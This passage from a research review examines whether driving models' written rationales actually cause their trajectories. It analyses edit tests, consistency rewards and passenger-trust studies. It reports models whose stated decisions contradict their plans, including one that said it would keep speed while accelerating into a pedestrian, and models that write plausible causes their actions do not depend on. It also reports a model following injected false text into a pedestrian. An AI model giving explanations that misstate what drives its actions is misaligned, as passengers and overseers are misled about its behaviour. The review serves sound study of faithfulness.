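The choice of measure better explains the different verdicts. Uber reports Cohen's *d*, the average shift divided by how much the shifts vary. For the two warnings it was about −1, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. But even a tiny shift can produce a large *d* if it hardly varies. Alpamayo 1's plan shortened by only 4.3 centimetres under the pedestrian warning, yet *d* was −0.853. Uber calculated that figure from the averages of whole runs, which vary less than single plans. KAIST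 instead divided the shift by the much larger shift from blanking every camera.

Neither yardstick compares the shift with the change needed to follow the text. A car that brakes at an ordinary 2 metres per second squared falls 4 metres behind its constant-speed position in two seconds. Uber's warnings to stop moved the planned position back by less than 0.4 metres, about a tenth of that distance. By this standard, even the "strongly causal" text had a weak effect on a single plan.

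The false sentence had a much larger effect over a whole drive, because Uber supplied it again at every step and the small losses of speed added up. After 5.9 seconds, the car had fallen behind by seven to ten times KAIST's largest shift at the end of a single plan. Uber's figure is more useful for judging the risk of a model repeating an invented obstacle for several seconds, while KAIST's is the better guide to how much one sentence matters.

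### Speed and steering

Uber's sentences were all about speed, while KAIST's averages combine edits to speed and direction. How KAIST's plans shifted is a clue to which mattered more. When a language model rewrote the decision, the end of the plan moved 3.3 times as far as the average point (2.093 metres against 0.639). A lasting change in acceleration would give a ratio of about 2.9, and so would a steady change in how sharply the car turns. If the car moved half a metre sideways early in the plan and stayed there, the ratio would be only slightly above 1.

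The effect KAIST found therefore probably comes mainly from speed changes or real turns rather than nudges. This is a rough inference from two averages. If it holds, text about speed could affect Alpamayo 1.5's plan while text about a small sideways move does little, and Uber's verdict and KAIST's poor left-right results for this model could both be right.

### A nudge to the left that ends on the right

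The two teams that got conflicting results on Alpamayo 1's steering used different rules for deciding whether a path matched the text. The images can't explain the conflict, because both teams used the same NVIDIA dataset.

Mayumu and colleagues required the path of a turn to move more than 1 metre in the stated direction. They give no rule for nudges or lane keeping, which both scored 100%. They can't have applied the turn rule to half-metre nudges, because even a perfectly executed one would fail. Every nudge passed whatever rule they used, so that rule may have been too loose to detect a mismatch.

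KAIST's rule has no threshold, so a path that ends even a centimetre to the left counts as moving left. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo 1.5's output as a path in the car's own coordinate frame, so "left" means left of the car's original heading.

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second on a road that bends right with a radius of 500 metres. In 6.4 seconds it covers 64 metres, and the centre of the lane moves about 64² / (2 × 500) = 4.1 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The model writes "nudge left" and carries out the nudge exactly:

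| | Measured from the original heading | Measured from the lane centre |
|---|---|---|
| Car at the start | 0 m | 0 m |
| Car at the end, without the nudge | 4.1 m right | 0 m |
| Car at the end, with the nudge | 3.6 m right | 0.5 m left |

KAIST's test would count this plan as contradicting its text, even if the bend were too slight to notice. Over 64 metres, any right-hand bend with a radius below about 4.1 kilometres would move the car further right than a half-metre nudge moves it left, and at that radius the road turns by less than one degree. The same would happen on a perfectly straight road if the car initially pointed half a degree to the right.

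If most of the stated moves were small, the direction of the road would largely determine the score, which would be close to one half however well the model followed its text. AutoVLA's high score fits this explanation, because its "left" and "right" paths on DriveLM ended 7.06 metres apart. That gap suggests real turns, and few bends in the road are sharp enough to cancel them out.

The bends are an inferred explanation for Alpamayo's low scores, and one of KAIST's figures counts against it. Bends should affect the "left" and "right" groups alike, so if Alpamayo 1.5 had carried out every nudge by half a metre, the median "left" path should have ended about a metre to the left of the median "right" path. The gap was 0.01 metres. But with only 155 cases, chance could easily change the gap by a metre if the cases were split evenly and the roads typically shifted the end points by about 5 metres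 either way.

Rescoring the plans relative to the lane would test this explanation. A rate well above one half would mean that the original rule had missed real agreement, while a rate still near one half would support KAIST's conclusion. Yu and colleagues have shown that the choice of reference matters for Alpamayo 1.5. Adding lane positions corrected false alarms on 21 plans, and for 16 of them, the two ways of measuring sideways movement differed by at least a metre. It also revealed a few mismatches that had looked consistent without the lane, so rescoring could also lower KAIST's rate.

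It is unlikely to remove every mismatch, since Yu and colleagues' annotators, who could see the road, still found some.

KAIST could also run a check that needs no map, by taking the scenes in which it changed "left" to "right" and measuring whether the new path lay to the right of the original. Both paths start from the same place on the same road, so the bend cancels out. This would test whether the word affects the steering, not whether the unedited path matches its text.

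### When the car ignores the edited text

Even if researchers agreed on a measure, a weak response to a changed intermediate result would be hard to interpret. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), a study of language models, compares how often a model's answer follows from its own intermediate result with how often the answer follows from that result after someone changes it. A large gap between the two rates means that the model looked consistent but ignored the change, because it had reached its answer by a shortcut from the input. The study treats this pattern as characteristic of unfaithful reasoning.

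A driving version would count how many plans carry out the stated maneuver before and after the edit. This count would be easier to interpret than Cohen's *d* or a percentage of the camera effect, but a driving model may be right to ignore the edit.

Suppose the edited text says the path is clear while the images still show a pedestrian. A model that follows the text hits the pedestrian, as Alpamayo 1.5 did in most of Uber's runs of this kind, while a model that stops anyway gets a low score for the influence of its text.

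Under Foutter and colleagues' definition, changing a fully faithful model's explanation from "lane keeping" to "turn right" must produce a right turn, and the scene must not restore the original action by another route. Such a model would have no protection against a false explanation, so a model can fail this definition because it has a sensible safety feature.

Training also does little to determine how the model responds to an edit. In most training examples, the images, the text and the human driver's path agree, so a model can learn to do equally well by relying on the images, the text or both. An edit creates a conflict that was rare in training, and the model's response partly reflects how it happens to handle unfamiliar input.

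For these reasons, a weak response in a scene with a visible hazard proves little. It would be stronger evidence when the images leave the decision open, for example when a car could either wait behind a double-parked van or pass it. If the text says "wait" and the car passes, the mismatch can't be explained by the model relying on images that showed the text to be false.

Even there, a weak response shows only that the text isn't a mediator, not that it names the wrong cause.

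### When the edited text moves the car

A strong response to a false rationale, such as the car slowing down, shows that a rationale can change the plan, but it doesn't show that the model's original rationale was responsible for the original plan. Similarly, a passenger who grabs the steering wheel and makes the car swerve can evidently steer, but that doesn't mean the passenger was steering before.

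Alpamayo 1.5 is a good example, since its plans respond to a changed decision but hardly change when the text is deleted.

Alpamayo 1 relies on its text somewhat more, and two very different tests gave compatible results. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj cut its text to one token on clean images, the average error against the human driver's path rose by 0.30 metres. The error can't rise by more than the path moves, so the paths must have moved by at least 0.30 metres on average. When KAIST deleted the text, the path moved 0.219 metres more than it did with a paraphrase. However, both edits also gave the model an unusual input.

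The table sets out what each kind of test can and can't establish:

| Test | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the unedited text with the path | Whether the car does what the text says, if the measure allows for the road | Whether the text affected the path |
| Replace the stated decision for one plan | Whether text can change the plan, and in which direction if the shift has a sign | Whether the original text shaped the original plan |
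| Delete the text | Whether the plan depends on having the text | Which part of the text mattered, or whether the empty input caused the change |
| Keep false text in place during a drive | How far small effects build up | How much ordinary, true text contributes |
| Erase the named object from the images | Whether the object affected the plan | Whether its effect passed through the text |
| Blur the images or add noise | Whether a change in the text is a warning that the path has changed | Whether one change caused the other |

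### Who has answered whom

Manalu and colleagues cite neither *VLADriveBench*, which appeared four months before their paper, nor Mayumu and colleagues, so they don't discuss either conflict. Uber's team had invited developers to repeat its tests on data like their models' training data. KAIST's edits come close to repeating the tests of single plans this way, but not the drives with false text or the test with a real obstacle.

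NVIDIA's published statements differ in emphasis. Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA wrote in May 2026 that the text and the trajectory may draw on shared internal representations without one governing the other. Their statement predates Uber's and KAIST's papers, so it isn't a reply to them. In its August fact sheet, NVIDIA still presents the text as a human-readable causal explanation. NVIDIA says Alpamayo 2 Super's trajectory generator works from the model's "internal representation", which leaves open how much the words contribute.

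None of the experiments compared here tested that model. It has been available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face since 4 August, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026), so outside teams could now run the same edits on it and score the results both in metres and relative to the lane.

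## Training the trajectory to follow the rationale: Pinocchio and Commit2Drive

When a model's trajectory depends only loosely on its rationale, developers can try to train the trajectory to follow the rationale more closely. NVIDIA tried this with a consistency reward for Alpamayo, and several models from 2026 use similar rewards. *STEER* (2026) scores agreement between the stated decision and the trajectory as 1 or 0, and *WorkDrive* (2026) compares the stated maneuver with the curvature of the path.

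Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMA*, measured the effect of such a reward. Their model first writes a meta-action, a short decision such as "decelerate, go straight", and then a trajectory. After supervised fine-tuning, the two agreed in 91.3% of cases. With reinforcement learning that rewarded only the trajectory, agreement was 88.5%, and adding a consistency reward raised it to 98.8%.

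DriveMA applies the consistency reward only to the trajectory tokens, so training pushes the trajectory towards the decision. A model trained with NVIDIA's reward could also change the decision to fit the trajectory. DriveMA's model has some incentive to use the decision, because it samples several decisions for each scene, and a trajectory computed from the images alone can't match them all when they differ. But another reward trains the decisions to match the human driver's, and once the sampled decisions are all the same, a trajectory computed from the images alone will match them just as well.

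Pinocchio goes further by rewarding consistency at every step of the rationale, and Commit2Drive does so by training the planner to carry out several different decisions in the same scene.

### Better driving without better text

Foutter and colleagues first asked whether reinforcement learning improves a model's text along with its driving. On 200 samples, they compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' rationales differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. Foutter and colleagues then checked which version's trajectory was closer to the human driver's, separately for sideways and forward movement.

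The sideways error fell most reliably in scenes where the newer version also had the better rationale. But it also fell where neither rationale matched the images, and where the older version's rationale was better. When the two rationales were similar in quality, forward movement improved by about the same amount whether or not they matched the scene. Foutter and colleagues call the link between text and driving weak and inconclusive.

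The comparison shows that a better trajectory doesn't guarantee a better explanation. It is weaker evidence about whether the trajectory depends on the text. Both versions might write "slow for the van", with the newer one braking at a better rate, and the sentence could still be guiding the car.

### Mechanistic faithfulness and five checks

Foutter and colleagues divide a rationale into a scene description *z*₁, a justification *z*₂ and a meta-action *z*₃, which is a pair of labels such as "yield" and "lane keeping". In their ideal model, each part depends only on the one before it:

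image *o* → *z*₁ → *z*₂ → *z*₃ → trajectory *a*

They call a model mechanistically faithful if this chain is the only route from the image to the trajectory. Formally, if an experimenter replaces part *k* of the text with *z*′ₖ, the result must be

p(*a* | do(*z*ₖ = *z*′ₖ), *o*, earlier text) = E[p(*a* | *z*₃)]

Here "do" marks an intervention, and E is the average over whatever the model writes after the change. The image *o* appears only on the left, so once someone has changed the text, the image cannot further affect the trajectory.

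No practical driving model could satisfy this definition literally, because a pair of labels is too coarse to plan a path from. Foutter and colleagues' planner also uses the image when it generates the trajectory. They consider the definition impractical to train for directly, so they replace it with five consistency checks on the finished output.

The table applies the checks to the earlier crosswalk scene, in which a van's brake lights alone caused the car to slow:

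| Check | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scene description match the image? | "A van is ahead and a pedestrian stands at the kerb" | Pass |
| Does the scene support the justification? | "The car slows to let the pedestrian cross" | Pass |
| Does the meta-action fit the justification? | "Yield, lane keeping" | Pass |
| Does the trajectory carry out the meta-action? | 7, 12, 15, 16 metres | Pass |
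| Does the trajectory fit the justification? | 7, 12, 15, 16 metres | Pass |

The rationale passes every check and still names the wrong cause. Foutter and colleagues accept that passing is not sufficient for faithfulness.

They also argue that passing is necessary, and prove that a mechanistically faithful model would always pass if the checks were perfectly accurate. But the proof assumes that when one part depends on another, the two also agree in meaning. A model that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes "pedestrian" and brakes because of that word would fail the first check, even though its text caused the braking. The checks are useful for catching false statements and driving that doesn't match the stated plan, but neither passing nor failing them shows whether the text caused the action.

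### Pinocchio, a critic used as a reward

Pinocchio is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that Foutter and colleagues trained to perform the five checks. They assembled 40,000 examples, a quarter from each of four sources:

- rationales that Google's Gemini had written for recorded human driving
- outputs of their own planner after supervised fine-tuning
- records in which they had swapped one part, such as the justification, with that of another scene
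- records in which Gemini had introduced one subtle contradiction

Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled each check as consistent or inconsistent, using the camera image, an overhead plot of the path and a chart of the car's speed. On 250 held-out examples, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent cases, was 87%. It was best at judging whether the meta-action fits the justification (94%) and worst at judging whether the scene supports the justification (78%).

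During reinforcement learning, the planner's reward is

*r* = −ADE + Σ log *P*ₑ + format

where *P*ₑ is Pinocchio's probability that check *e* is consistent, and the last term penalises malformed output. Suppose Pinocchio gives all five checks a probability of 0.95. The sum of the logarithms is −0.26. If one check falls to 0.05, the sum falls to −3.20. Since the terms have equal weight, that one failure costs as much reward as an extra 2.9 metres of average displacement error. The planner therefore has a strong incentive to avoid even a single obvious contradiction.

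Foutter and colleagues trained the planner on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared Pinocchio with other rewards, starting from the same supervised model each time:

| Reward | ADE | All five checks passed | Description matches image | Trajectory carries out meta-action | Trajectory fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
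| Trajectory error | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Judge comparing output with the reference | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent rationales, and its trajectories were only about 4% less accurate than those of the model trained on trajectory error alone. But rewarding the trajectory alone, without considering the text, had already raised the consistency pass rate from 27.7% to 43.4%. This is most likely because the text already described roughly what the human driver did, and the trajectories moved closer to the human's driving.

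Gemini's many roles also weaken the result. It wrote the planner's training rationales with access to the driver's next six seconds of movement, labelled Pinocchio's training data, and scored the final outputs. Foutter and colleagues checked it against four human annotators on 100 rationales. Excluding ties, it agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check, so it is a reasonable substitute for human judges of consistency. But Pinocchio was trained on Gemini's labels, while the judge-based reward used an off-the-shelf Qwen model, so part of Pinocchio's 3.9-point lead may come from learning Gemini's grading tendencies. The lead was 2.4 points on American scenes.

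The instructions given to Gemini also differed from the formal scheme. Gemini had to compare the justification with the image and disregard the scene description, so its labels didn't measure whether the justification followed from the description.

### Rewarding dependence on the text directly

Two of the other rewards that Foutter and colleagues tried were closer to their causal definition than Pinocchio is. One rewarded text that made the model more confident in its own trajectory:

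log p(*a* | *o*, *z*) − log p(*a* | *o*)

The average of this quantity over many outputs estimates the conditional mutual information that Mayumu and colleagues wanted to be zero. Training increased it here, and 25.0% of outputs passed all five checks, slightly below the supervised model's 27.7%.

The other reward compared the probability of the model's trajectory under its own rationale with its probability after swapping in five rationales for different maneuvers. The reward increased with the gap between them. With this reward, 43.9% of outputs passed all the checks, hardly more than with trajectory error alone.

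Foutter and colleagues scored both models only on consistency, so these results do not show that rewarding dependence fails. A model could depend more on its text without becoming more consistent. They also don't report editing the Pinocchio-trained planner's text to see whether its trajectory follows the edit. Running this test would be much easier than training for it, and its result is the main evidence missing from the paper.

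### Sixty-six scenes with an added hazard

Foutter and colleagues did change the images. They had Gemini paint a hazard into 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a fallen cyclist or an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane. Gemini then compared each model's output before and after the change:

| Model | Text responded correctly | Trajectory responded correctly | Both, and consistently |
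|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained on trajectory error | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues describe the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5, but that is about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. The difference in how often the trajectory responded is more substantial, at about 21 scenes against 10.

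The Pinocchio-trained model responded correctly in its text in about 12 scenes and in its trajectory in about 21. If the two were unrelated, both would be correct in about 12 × 21 / 66 = 3.8 scenes, which is close to the five that Gemini counted. So this test gives little evidence that identifying a hazard in its text helped the model avoid it. All the models scored poorly, though none had trained on AI-generated images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the scores as only a rough indication.

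### MindDrive and the decision that selects nothing

Commit2Drive instead gives the planner the decision as a separate input. It builds on *MindDrive* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tried to connect decisions and trajectories. MindDrive uses one language model with two small sets of added weights, one for choosing a decision, such as "slow down", and one for turning decisions into trajectories. The model was first trained by imitation to pair each decision with its own trajectory. It then drove in the CARLA simulator, with a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or another serious fault. This second stage updated only the part that chooses decisions.

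This lets the model learn by trial and error from a handful of options instead of an unlimited range of trajectories. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the phrase accurately describes the trajectory. If the trajectory paired with "maintain moderate speed" earns the highest reward, the model learns to choose that phrase, even if the trajectory accelerates.

*Commit2Drive*, from Durham University, tested the released MindDrive model and found that its stated speed decision differed from its planned trajectory in 83.5% of frames. In one run, MindDrive repeatedly output a decision to maintain speed while its planned trajectories accelerated, and it hit a pedestrian. The mismatch came partly from MindDrive's training text, in which the speed decisions matched what the expert driver did over the next three seconds in only 40.0% of frames.

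The 83.5% probably overstates the problem. The Durham researchers counted "maintain moderate speed" as a decision to keep the current speed, but a slow-moving car could reasonably speed up to reach a moderate speed. When they considered only whether the model said it would yield (slow or stop), the mismatch was 19.8%. But most frames involved no yielding, so two unrelated outputs would also agree often, and the measured agreement was only slightly better than that.

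The researchers got stronger evidence by forcing MindDrive to make particular speed decisions. The model generates seven candidate trajectories, one for each speed decision, and the decision selects one of them. The selected trajectory matched the forced decision in only 27% to 30% of frames. In 86% of a set of 3,434 frames, all seven candidates amounted to the same maneuver, so changing the decision usually didn't change the maneuver.

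### Why imitation lets a planner ignore the decision

The Durham researchers prove that training on human driving alone does not favor a planner that uses the decision it receives over one that ignores it. For any planner that uses the decision, there is a second planner that ignores it, infers the human driver's decision from the scene, and outputs the trajectory the first planner would have produced from that decision. In recorded human driving, the decision supplied is always the human driver's, so the two planners produce the same trajectories and have the same training error.

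Such training also does not determine what a planner does when given any other decision. The same problem makes responses to edited text hard to interpret.

The proof assumes that the scene determines the human's decision, but it doesn't at a junction with no navigation instruction. The proof also shows only that a planner can ignore the decision, not that it will.

### How Commit2Drive makes the decision matter

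In Commit2Drive, the model states a commitment made up of a speed decision *d* (stop, slow, keep speed or accelerate) and a target value θ. The target is a stopping distance for "stop" and a final speed for the other decisions. A fixed rule can identify the decision in any three-second trajectory. A final speed below 0.5 metres per second is a stop, a speed change of more than 1 metre per second is slowing or accelerating, and anything else is keeping speed.

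The commitment reaches the planner in four steps:

1. The model's object detectors produce short factual sentences, such as "Traffic light: red, affects ego."
2. The language model uses these sentences and the images to choose *d* and θ.
3. A lookup table, which the Durham researchers call the Maneuver Bank, converts the commitment and the current speed *v*₀ into a code of 64 numbers, *z* = E[*d*] + ψ(*d*, θ, *v*₀). E[*d*] is the stored entry for the decision, and ψ is a small network that adjusts it.
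4. The planner combines *z*, and a speed profile derived from it, with its own summary of the scene to produce the trajectory.

*z* depends only on the commitment and the current speed, so unlike the keys and values that Alpamayo's decoder receives, it can't carry anything else about the scene. But the planner has its own summary of the scene in step 4 and could rely on that alone.

To prevent this, the Durham researchers trained it on alternative decisions. Software creates these by keeping the human driver's path and changing only the speed. For a car moving at 8 metres per second, "slow" ends at 5.6 metres per second after three seconds and "accelerate" at 9.5. The software discards any version that would hit another road user or break one of three traffic rules, leaving an average of 2.67 decisions per training frame. The planner then has to produce different trajectories from the same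 images, and only the commitment indicates which one is right, so a planner that ignored it would fail on most scenes.

This training made the largest difference of any component. Without the alternatives, the mismatch between the stated decision and the trajectory rose from 2.0% to 25.0%. The trajectory followed every decision the researchers forced in 32.4% of frames, down from 99.0%.

### The decision, the plan and the actual drive

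The Durham researchers also tested SimLingo, an earlier model that writes a commentary and follows written instructions. The first two rows below come from the same ten simulated routes, while the third uses other sets of frames.

| | MindDrive | SimLingo | Commit2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated decision differs from the planned trajectory | 80.1% | 59.6% | 1.8% |
| Stated decision differs from what the car then does | 80.2% | 19.4% | 52.4% |
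| Trajectory carries out a decision the researchers forced | 27–30% | 32% on average | At least 99% |

The third row is the best evidence so far that developers can make a stated decision control a trajectory, because it measures the effect of changing only the decision, which a consistency score does not.

A driving model that follows outside instructions may still not follow its own commentary, so developers have to train the trajectory specifically to do so. SimLingo's trajectory followed outside instructions to stop, slow down or speed up in 94% to 100% of cases, but when the researchers changed the model's commentary, the trajectory followed the changed version only 32% of the time.

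The 1.8% applies only to a single plan. The car makes a new plan at every step, and its actual movement over the next few seconds differed from the stated decision more than half the time. SimLingo's commentary matched the car's later movement much more often, even though it often contradicted the car's current plan. The second row matters more than the first to a passenger reading the screen.

The 1.8% is not guaranteed, either. The Durham researchers' ideal formula accepts a trajectory only if the fixed rule classifies it as the stated decision. In training, they replaced this condition with penalties for mismatches, and nothing enforces it while the car drives. In an unfamiliar scene, the planner could still fall back on its own summary of the images. The researchers also did not use their rule to check plans during driving, as the kind of monitor Yu and colleagues studied would.

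Even if the planner were guaranteed to follow its decisions, the car would be only as safe as those decisions. In the larger of the two tests, the published counts imply that about a fifth of the alternative decisions the researchers forced would have caused a collision or broken a traffic rule. The planner followed nearly all of those too, which is the tradeoff between faithfulness and robustness that Uber's researchers described. While driving, Commit2Drive rules out keeping speed or accelerating when it detects a red light for its lane, but it has no such rule for pedestrians.

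### Whether the reason is constrained

Commit2Drive constrains the decision but not the reason for it. Its decision sentence follows a template equivalent to "The car should slow to 4 metres per second and follow the lane", with no "because" clause. The code *z* would be the same whether the model slowed for the pedestrian or the van. If a developer added "because a pedestrian is crossing" to the sentence, the training would do nothing to make that reason true.

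The factual sentences in step 1 are the closest thing to reasons. They are part of the input to the decision, so they could have influenced it, but a list of up to six nearby objects doesn't show which one mattered. Researchers could find out by deleting one sentence at a time and checking whether the decision changes. They would also have to remove the object that sentence describes from the images, because the language model receives those too.

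Pinocchio does check the justification, but only for whether the scene supports it and whether it fits the maneuver. It would reject "slowing for the pedestrian" on an empty road. In the crosswalk scene, it would probably accept either the pedestrian or the van as the reason, since both are visible and either could justify slowing down. To reward the correct reason, developers would need to find out which object caused the model to slow, for example by erasing each in turn and having the model plan again. Repeating this throughout training would be slow, but a smaller set of tests could check the finished model.

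### Reasoning about a plan before carrying it out

A model can also criticise its own plan. *Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes CF-VLA, a model from NVIDIA and its academic partners that writes a sequence of meta-actions for the next 6.4 seconds. It can then write a paragraph about what would go wrong, revise the meta-actions and plan a trajectory from the new version. In one example, the first plan fails to slow for a crossing pedestrian, and the revised plan slows and waits.

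The trajectories seem to follow the meta-actions. In the version without self-criticism, supplying the correct meta-actions reduced the error of the best of six trajectories from 0.841 to 0.483 metres. But the correct meta-actions were taken from the human driver's future path, so supplying them partly gives the model the answer, as CoVLA's replacement captions did.

The evidence that the criticism itself helps is weaker. Without route information, the first version of CF-VLA had an error of 0.765 metres, compared with 0.841 for the model it started from. Peng and colleagues also trained a model on the same selected difficult scenes without the written criticism. Its error was 0.791, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from extra training on those scenes. The model without criticism was slightly better when error was averaged over the six trajectories instead of taken from the best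 one, at 1.504 metres against 1.561. When Peng and colleagues made CF-VLA criticise every plan, its revised meta-actions were less accurate than its first ones.

*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, November 2026) tested what models learn from text about alternative events. Oh and Lee trained five general vision-language models on videos of road accidents. The models described what had happened, wrote what would have prevented it, and then chose to stop, decelerate or keep speed. For comparison, they also trained the same models without the text about prevention.

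Training with the extra text made most of the models more cautious. On ordinary videos without accidents, one Qwen model chose to stop or decelerate 69% of the time when trained with the text and 25% when trained without it. An analysis of which parts of the image the models relied on found little difference between those trained with the text and those trained without it.

Oh and Lee then hid objects in the frames before each collision. Human participants changed their decisions most often when the object that caused the accident was hidden. The Qwen model trained with the extra text changed its decision in 52.4% of cases when the cause was hidden, 54.6% when an irrelevant object was hidden and 51.9% when part of the background was hidden. The model had learned to write about causes, but its decisions were no more sensitive to the actual cause than to irrelevant objects or the background.

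These were general models choosing among three actions, and Oh and Lee caution that their results may not apply to specialised driving models. The models' decisions also changed often under every kind of masking, which suggests that they were unstable to begin with. CF-VLA differs too in that it learns to predict the consequences of its own plan rather than explain an accident afterwards. The same masking test would show whether CF-VLA revises its plan because of the pedestrian it mentions.

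## Passengers' trust when the car explains itself, rightly or wrongly

Researchers can find out what made a car slow down by hiding an object from the driving model or editing its text, but a passenger has only the view through the windows, the car's motion and the explanation. Experiments with people show that explanations can raise trust and that obvious mistakes lower it. There is much less evidence on whether people trust the car in the right situations.

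### Trust and calibrated trust

Most of these experiments measure trust by asking people how comfortable, safe or confident they feel. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual reliability.

Suppose a driver supervises a car that handles most scenes well and a few badly. Without explanations, the driver leaves the car alone in 90% of the scenes it can handle and 60% of those it can't. With explanations, the figures are 95% and 85%. The driver trusts the car more, which would count as a success on a trust questionnaire, but the gap between the two figures has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10, so the driver has become worse at judging when to step in.

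*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) treats appropriate reliance as the goal and warns against using passenger satisfaction as a substitute for it. Passengers can rate an assistant favourably while trying to get round its refusal to speed.

### True explanations, before and after the car acts

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested spoken messages on 64 students in a driving simulator at Stanford. The students drove, but the car braked automatically for hazards. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both combined in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

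Messages that gave a reason raised acceptance of the car from 21.35 to 24.32, on a scale built from four ten-point ratings. Drivers reported the most anxiety, annoyance and frustration when the message gave both the car's action and the reason, and the least when it gave the reason alone (15.57 against 11.75). Yet drivers who heard the combined message ran over the road's edge least often, 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only "Car is braking". Running over the edge was the only one of six driving measures that differed significantly, and each group had just 16 people, so the safety result needs repeating.

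Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, studied the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulated car that did all the driving. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes. The car either explained its actions seven seconds beforehand, explained them within a second afterwards, asked permission first, or gave no explanation.

Du and colleagues found that people trusted the car most when it explained an action before taking it. Trust ratings were significantly higher than with no explanation (p = 0.013) or an explanation afterward (p = 0.018). But when the researchers averaged the ratings for early and late explanations, trust was no higher than with no explanation. None of the conditions significantly changed anxiety. The drives also contained different events, which may account for some of the differences.

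The benefit may have come more from the warning than from the reason, since each early message gave both. Seven seconds is also longer than Alpamayo plans ahead. The rationales in its training data usually come only half a second before the car reacts, so a passenger would still be listening to such a sentence when the braking began.

### Wrong explanations for identical driving

All the explanations in those two experiments were true. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) introduced errors into the explanations while keeping the driving the same. Their 232 participants (average age 23.6) watched simulated drives online in videos of 10 to 30 seconds, which showed situations such as passing a cyclist or stopping for someone who runs into the road. The car always drove correctly and lawfully.

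Each participant saw nine scenarios three times, with a different explanation each time. The explanations were spoken and shown on the dashboard. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version changed the pedestrian to a cyclist, so the action was right but the reason was wrong. The third was "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road", which was wrong about both.

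| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

A wrong reason alone cut confidence in the driving by about a point and a half, although the driving was identical. When the explanation also misstated the action, confidence fell by almost another half point if the action described would have caused a crash. Participants later rated the explanations' accuracy as more important to their decisions than the car's driving ability.

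The study's design may partly explain the size of these effects. Participants saw the same drive with three different explanations, so they would almost certainly notice that the explanations disagreed. Kaufman and colleagues suggest showing each scenario only once in future studies. The study also had no condition without explanations, so it doesn't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Participants' general trust in automated vehicles hardly changed over the session, but they felt they understood the vehicles' decisions less well afterwards.

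Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that errors in the car's explanations reduced participants' confidence in its driving. Whether the participants were right to lose confidence depends on how the explanations are produced. If the explanation and the trajectory rely on the same perception of the scene, calling a pedestrian a cyclist is evidence that the car misidentified someone, which could affect how it drives at the next crossing. If a separate model writes the commentary, as LINGO-1 did, the mistake isn't evidence about the driving.

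Passengers can't tell these two cases apart by listening. In *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, Hardin (2026) argues that in-car assistants often present themselves as the driving system when they only observe it, and that nobody has studied how passengers react to learning this. Hardin also cites an experiment in which giving the driving and entertainment systems separate voices made no significant difference to trust.

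### Vague explanations hide the errors

A developer who wants to avoid the penalty for errors could make the explanations more accurate, or make them so vague that passengers don't notice the errors. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) compared vague and specific explanations in a virtual-reality simulator study of 39 people. Each person took three rides of about four minutes. The car drove safely throughout, and any perception errors had no effect on its driving.

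On the vague ride, the explanations called every pedestrian a "road user", every other moving object a "vehicle" and every traffic light a "traffic sign", without giving its colour. On the other two rides, the explanations were specific and revealed the perception errors. Participants then gave ratings from 1 to 7:

| Ride | Explanations with a visible error | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over |
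|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, few errors | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, many errors | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Anxiety was significantly higher on the ride with many visible errors than on either of the other two. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the vague ride and the ride with few errors had almost equal scores.

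On the vague ride, the car would have used the same wording whether it misidentified half the objects around it or none of them, so passengers' sense of safety could not have reflected how well the car perceived the road. Their trust was therefore not calibrated, although it was comfortable for them and convenient for developers.

### Explanations from language models

The explanations in these experiments came from scripts or templates. More recent studies have used language models, which can produce fluent text for almost any scene. In *What's Happening* (2025), a language model explained the car's actions to passengers. Trust rose significantly in ordinary conditions (by more than 30%), in low visibility and during emergency braking. Explaining a car's actions doesn't help it detect objects in fog, so the higher trust in low visibility was an improvement only if passengers had trusted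 the car too little before.

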